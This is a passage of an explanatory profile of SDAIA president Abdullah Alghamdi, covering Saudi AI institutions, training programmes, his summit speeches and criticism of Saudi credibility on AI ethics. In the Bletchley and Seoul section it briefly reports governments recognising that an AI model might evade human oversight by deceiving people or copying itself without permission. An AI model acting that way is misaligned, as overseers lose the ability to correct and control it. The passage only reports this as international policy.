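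Alghamdi reportedly chaired SCAI, but the evidence is thin and the dates are unclear. If he did, he had a role in selling AI while leading the authority that made data rules. SCAI belonged to PIF, so his chairmanship would not have made it part of SDAIA.

On 12 May 2025, the crown prince launched Humain, a PIF company with much wider ambitions, which he chairs. Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025) lists its business as including data centres, cloud services, AI models that work in Arabic, and finished products. SCAI became part of Humain the same year. In its closing notice, SCAI (2025) called the change "more than a merger" and directed visitors to Humain. Any chairmanship Alghamdi still held presumably ended then, or at least lost its purpose.

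In October 2025, PIF and the state oil company Aramco signed a non-binding agreement to combine their AI businesses in Humain, with PIF keeping a majority stake (Wamda, *PIF, Aramco join forces through HUMAIN to accelerate Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions*, 2025). They completed the deal by November 2026, and Aramco now owns 49% of Humain.

This leaves a fairly clear division of work, with Humain building and selling AI while SDAIA handles government data, public services, rules and training. They overlap mainly in developing AI, a task the 2020 strategy gave to the NCAI, SDAIA's AI centre. In late 2025, after Humain's launch, Alghamdi still described the centre as SDAIA's "innovation and artificial intelligence arm". Both also work on cloud computing, though SDAIA's cloud is for the government.

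Humain has probably reduced Alghamdi's influence over the commercial side of Saudi AI, where much of the money is. It has also put him in an awkward position as a regulator, because SDAIA enforces the data protection law against companies, and Humain, the country's most prominent AI company, has the same chairman as SDAIA's board. He might still act against Humain if it broke the law, but that would be harder than acting against an ordinary firm.

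### The Year of Artificial Intelligence

After the cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, Alghamdi called on public institutions, private companies and the rest of society to take part. He said the year would unify national efforts, show what Saudi Arabia could do with data and AI, and strengthen its voice in international discussions, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President*. He presented the decision as the crown prince's vision. His statement contained no new targets for the year.

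SDAIA's clearest result so far is in training. It started the One Million Saudis in AI programme (SAMAI) in 2025 and had passed its goal by 15 September 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia trains over 1m people in push for ethical AI* (Joudah, 2026). The result was announced by Ahmed Al-Ghamdi, who leads SDAIA's training work and is not the president, Abdullah Alghamdi. He said the programme taught people to use AI in their work and daily lives, and that much of it dealt with ethics, responsible use and looking after data.

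Reaching a million people in about a year is impressive, even for basic training. It is less clear how much they learned, since someone who took a short introduction counts the same as someone who took a long course. The total is also a poor measure of progress toward the strategy's targets for specialists and experts, who need years of education.

In November, SDAIA launched its Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative in universities across the country. The initiative consists of seminars, panel discussions, workshops and consultations (Hassan, 2026, *SDAIA launches Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative in universities*). SDAIA wants it to spread knowledge of new technologies, encourage their responsible use and help academics turn ideas into working products. The last aim is similar to Alghamdi's earlier work in technology transfer at King Saud University. But the initiative began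 with only six weeks of the year left, so it will probably have to continue into 2027 to produce much more than events.

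## What has he said in public about AI ethics and governance?

Since 2023 Alghamdi has spoken for Saudi Arabia at several of the main international meetings on AI. He has consistently said that countries should agree on common principles and then adapt their policies to their own cultures and priorities. He has also talked about privacy, bias and inequality. No public statement by him about losing control of advanced AI has turned up, though Saudi Arabia joined two international statements that mention the risk.

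Many reports of his speeches come from the state-run Saudi Press Agency, which mostly paraphrases him, so direct quotations are fairly rare.

### Bletchley Park, Kranj and Seoul

Alghamdi spoke at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held for governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit was about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. He called for a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and for cooperation on them, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023). He expected AI to change societies, economies and institutions, and wanted people to experiment with ways of adapting. Much of the rest of the speech was about AI's benefits. He announced a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with up to 92% accuracy, and described a programme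 with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women worldwide in AI skills.

On the first day he joined two discussions, one about unforeseen advances in AI and the other about what scientists should do, according to Leaders MENA's *Saudi Arabian Official Participates in UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the first group expected AI to keep surprising its developers, and noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after releasing it openly. The second wanted new designs with off switches that nobody can remove. The summaries do not attribute views to individual participants, so his contribution is unclear. Loss of control had a separate roundtable, and no report lists him as a participant.

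Saudi Arabia was one of 28 countries that signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration*, 2023). The signatories accepted that frontier AI could cause serious harm, including through "unintended issues of control". On the second day, Alghamdi and the Dutch digitalisation minister discussed a framework of international controls for advanced AI, but Arab News does not explain what the controls would be.

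On 5 February 2024 he addressed a ministerial session at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Kranj, Slovenia. He mainly promoted the planned UNESCO-backed ethics centre in Riyadh (ICAIRE), which had just hosted two regional sessions on how ready governments were to apply UNESCO's approach. Asharq Al-Awsat also reported that he argued for AI that works in Arabic. He said that Muslims make up nearly a quarter of the world's population, so progress in AI had to be "comprehensive and culturally sensitive".

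The next safety summit was in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. At a roundtable there, Alghamdi praised open-source AI, which developers publish for others to use and modify. He said it gave small developers access to advanced tools and made the technology more transparent, according to Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024). The risks he described were mostly to privacy and data security. He wanted strict data protection laws, standardised around the world but adapted to local culture and economic conditions. Those two aims are hard to combine, and he did not say which should take priority. His reported remarks also do not address the problem, raised at Bletchley Park, that an openly released model cannot be withdrawn.

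Alghamdi represented Saudi Arabia at the Seoul summit, where it joined 26 other countries in a closing statement, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024). The countries promised to assess significant AI risks. They also recognised that a model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This describes loss of control fairly clearly, but because it is the joint position of 27 governments, it does not show how seriously Alghamdi himself takes the risk.

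### The Global AI Summit

SDAIA has its own conference in Riyadh, the Global AI Summit, also called GAIN.

| Edition | Date | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| First | October 2020 | Largely online |
| Second | 13–15 September 2022 | Over 15,000 participants and 200 speakers |
| Third | 10–12 September 2024 | 456 speakers and 150 sessions planned |
| Fourth | 7–9 September 2027 | Postponed from 15–17 September 2026 |

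The 2022 figures come from *Global AI Summit wraps up in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, a notice on Sovereign Group's business services site. It quotes Esam Al-Wagait's closing remarks but does not quote Alghamdi.

Alghamdi spoke more freely than usual at a press conference before the third summit. He told Alhamawi (2024), in *Ethics first, then AI*, that the "N" in GAIN stood for "next", "now" and "never". "Never" referred to ethics, "where AI has to stop". He promised that the summit would discuss this "big time", but the article gives no example of something AI should never do.

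Discussing misuse of AI, he pointed to SDAIA's policies on data sharing and freedom of information, its principles for generative AI, and recent guidelines on children's data. Most of these are rules for handling information and would do less to stop someone from using AI for fraud or cyberattacks. At the same event, Yasser Al Onaizan, head of the NCAI, said policies were not enough and developers had to build ethics into their systems from the start.

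The summit also produced the Riyadh Charter for AI Ethics in the Islamic World, which Alghamdi later presented abroad as one of the country's main contributions.

In November 2025 SDAIA announced the fourth Global AI Summit for September 2026, and Alghamdi thanked the crown prince, the summit's patron (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025)). On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before the opening, SDAIA postponed the summit by a year. It said its international partners had asked for more time to discuss the programme because AI was developing so quickly, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026). UNESCO's ethics forum took place in Riyadh in the week reserved for the summit. The clash may have been part of the reason for the postponement, though SDAIA did not mention it.

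### SDAIA's AI ethics principles

Alghamdi told Alhamawi that SDAIA had based its ethics framework on UNESCO's, meaning the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. UNESCO's list has ten principles and SDAIA's has seven:

- integrity and fairness: systems should not discriminate against people or groups
- privacy and security: developers should protect personal data and guard systems against attack
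- humanity: AI should respect human rights and cultural values
- social and environmental benefits: it should be useful to society and avoid damaging the environment
- reliability and safety: it should work as intended without causing harm
- transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out how a system reached a decision that affects them
- accountability and responsibility: identifiable people should answer for what a system does

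Alghamdi dates the principles to 2022. That was when SDAIA published a draft for public comment; the finished version is from September 2023.

The document sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, much like the European Union's AI Act. Systems with little or no risk, such as spam filters, face no restrictions. Those with limited risk should follow the principles. High-risk systems, which could affect basic rights, should also pass assessments before and after they are deployed. The document does not allow systems with "unacceptable" risk, including those that exploit children or profile people socially. This is probably the closest thing in SDAIA's rules to Alghamdi's "never".

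But the principles are guidance and have no penalties of their own. An organisation that ignored them would break the law only if it also violated a binding rule, such as the data protection law. The EU's bans, by contrast, carry large fines.

His speeches match the principles quite well on fairness, privacy and social benefit. He has said much less about reliability and safety, such as how developers should test a powerful model or who should decide whether it is too dangerous to release. On accountability, he tends to discuss countries and companies in general. He does not seem to have said in public who should hold SDAIA accountable for its own systems.

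### Paris, Washington and New Delhi

The Internet Governance Forum, which met in Riyadh in December 2024, lists Alghamdi as a speaker. His session was about transparency and explainability, but no account of his remarks has turned up.

On 10 February 2025 he spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in a session attended by French President Emmanuel Macron and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. He argued that governments, businesses, civil society and underrepresented communities should all have a role in shaping AI. He said that without a range of views, AI could worsen inequality, reinforce bias and favour certain groups (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage*, 2025).

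In Paris he called Saudi Arabia a pioneering model of AI governance. His main evidence was that it had listed 65 policies with the policy observatory of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, more than any country except the United States and Britain. He also mentioned a new Arabic-language observatory for AI policies and incidents in the Middle East. The number of policies is weak evidence because it doesn't measure how well they work, and the OECD database even lists the Global AI Summit as a policy initiative. The incident observatory could be more useful if it records failures by government systems as well as by companies.

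At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, Alghamdi joined officials and investors from both countries in a session called "The Digital Blueprint For Tomorrow's AI World". Leaders MENA reported that he spoke mainly about SDAIA's structure and infrastructure, an unsurprising emphasis for an audience of investors, and said Saudi Arabia was becoming a global hub for AI innovation. The report mentions SDAIA's policy work but includes nothing else on ethics.

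He spoke about governance again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, telling a ministerial session that Saudi Arabia was making AI a "trusted national capability". He seems to have meant AI that the state can rely on to improve services, competitiveness and quality of life. Arab News reported that the plan had three pillars: training people, building infrastructure for AI across the economy, and governing AI so that it stays "responsible and measurable". The governance would be based on a national framework in line with international standards. The risk management framework that SDAIA released that July was probably at least part of what he had in mind.

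At the same conference that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might need an international body for AI like the one for nuclear energy. Alghamdi's speech, as reported, included no similar proposal.

Other officials also speak for Saudi Arabia on AI. The communications minister, Abdullah Al-Sawahah, was to lead the Saudi delegation to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with Alghamdi as a member, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

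### The 2026 UNESCO forum

SDAIA organised UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI with UNESCO and ICAIRE. It began on 14 September 2026 with a closed session for 60 ministers, and the opening ceremony was the next day. About 1,200 people took part.

Alghamdi told UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Riyadh to "turn shared principles into action". Hassan (2026), in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*, and Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) both attribute the phrase to him. He also called for AI governance that was "inclusive, accountable and people centered". He wanted countries to start from common principles and fit their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts.

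According to a longer Arabic report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Alghamdi said that worries about the rapid development of advanced AI made it necessary to build on UNESCO's principles with policies that countries can carry out, effective tools for managing risk, and institutions able to apply both. The Arabic phrase describing the policies, *qabila lil-tanfidh*, can mean "enforceable" or "workable". "Workable" fits SDAIA's practice better, because its ethics principles and risk framework are both voluntary.

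As evidence of Saudi progress, he listed the 2021 data protection law, the ethics principles, the new risk framework and a set of "AI ethics tags", which appear to be labels for organisations that follow the principles. He also said that SDAIA had accredited more than 12,000 specialists and experts, over half the 2020 strategy's target for 2030.

He made his most concrete commitment the day before. According to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, he announced at a press briefing a second stage of the SAMAI programme, which will train specialists for energy, health, industry, education and agriculture. He gave no target number or deadline in the reported remarks. He also mentioned a new policy framework for the responsible use of AI.

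### Which risks does he name?

In his public statements on AI ethics, Alghamdi raises privacy most often. His Paris speech focused on bias and inequality. He has also discussed misuse, but mainly as a problem of data policy.

He has been vague about AI's effect on jobs. In Paris he listed labour markets among the things AI was changing, but he did not predict job losses or propose help for people who lose work. He usually recommends training as the response to economic change.

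His statements about advanced AI are also general. At Bletchley Park he talked about the risks of frontier AI, and in 2026 about worries over its rapid development, but the reports don't specify which dangers he meant. The lack of a reported statement on loss of control suggests that the subject has not been a priority in his public work, but it doesn't show that he dismisses the risk. He may have discussed it in closed sessions or in speeches that the press did not cover in full. At the 2026 forum, by comparison, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency spoke directly about growing concern over AI safety and oversight of AI's increasing capabilities.

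### Is Saudi Arabia a credible voice on AI ethics?

The main objection is about human rights. Human Rights Watch (2017) criticised UNESCO for holding an earlier event in Riyadh, a forum for non-governmental organisations, because the Saudi government did not allow independent groups to operate and jailed human rights advocates. Mohammed bin Salman's foundation had helped organise the forum. The criticism was not about AI, but it applies to Alghamdi's argument in Paris that civil society should help shape the technology, because people can do little of that in a country where they risk prison for criticising the government. Freedom House's more recent findings on surveillance and online speech suggest that the problem remains.

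Others have questioned the rules themselves. In December 2025 Arab News published a report on AI in the region's media that called Saudi efforts "far from the comprehensive frameworks seen in Europe". Mazen Hayek, a media strategist who took part, said Arab consumers faced serious risks with "no regulatory shield". His claim about the whole region is too strong for Saudi Arabia, where SDAIA enforces the data protection law, but he has a stronger case on AI itself because SDAIA's main instruments there are voluntary.

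Saudi officials often answer criticism by pointing to international recognition. UNA's *UNESCO selects Saudi Arabia to host the most important* (2026), from the news agency union of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, stresses that UNESCO chose the country to host its AI ethics forum. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*, the culture minister, Prince Bader bin Abdullah, said that hosting the forum reflected Saudi Arabia's "advanced position" in supporting global dialogue and its commitment to responsible AI. UNESCO's choice shows that it is willing to work with the Saudi government on AI ethics, but it does little to answer concerns about human rights, since UNESCO works with governments of all kinds.

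Alghamdi's own position is a better reply to the comparison with Europe. If countries should adapt common principles to their own circumstances, Saudi Arabia has no duty to copy European law, and voluntary rules may be a sensible start while the technology is changing so fast. This argument is much weaker on surveillance and free speech, because a government could use "cultural context" to excuse practices the common principles are supposed to prevent.
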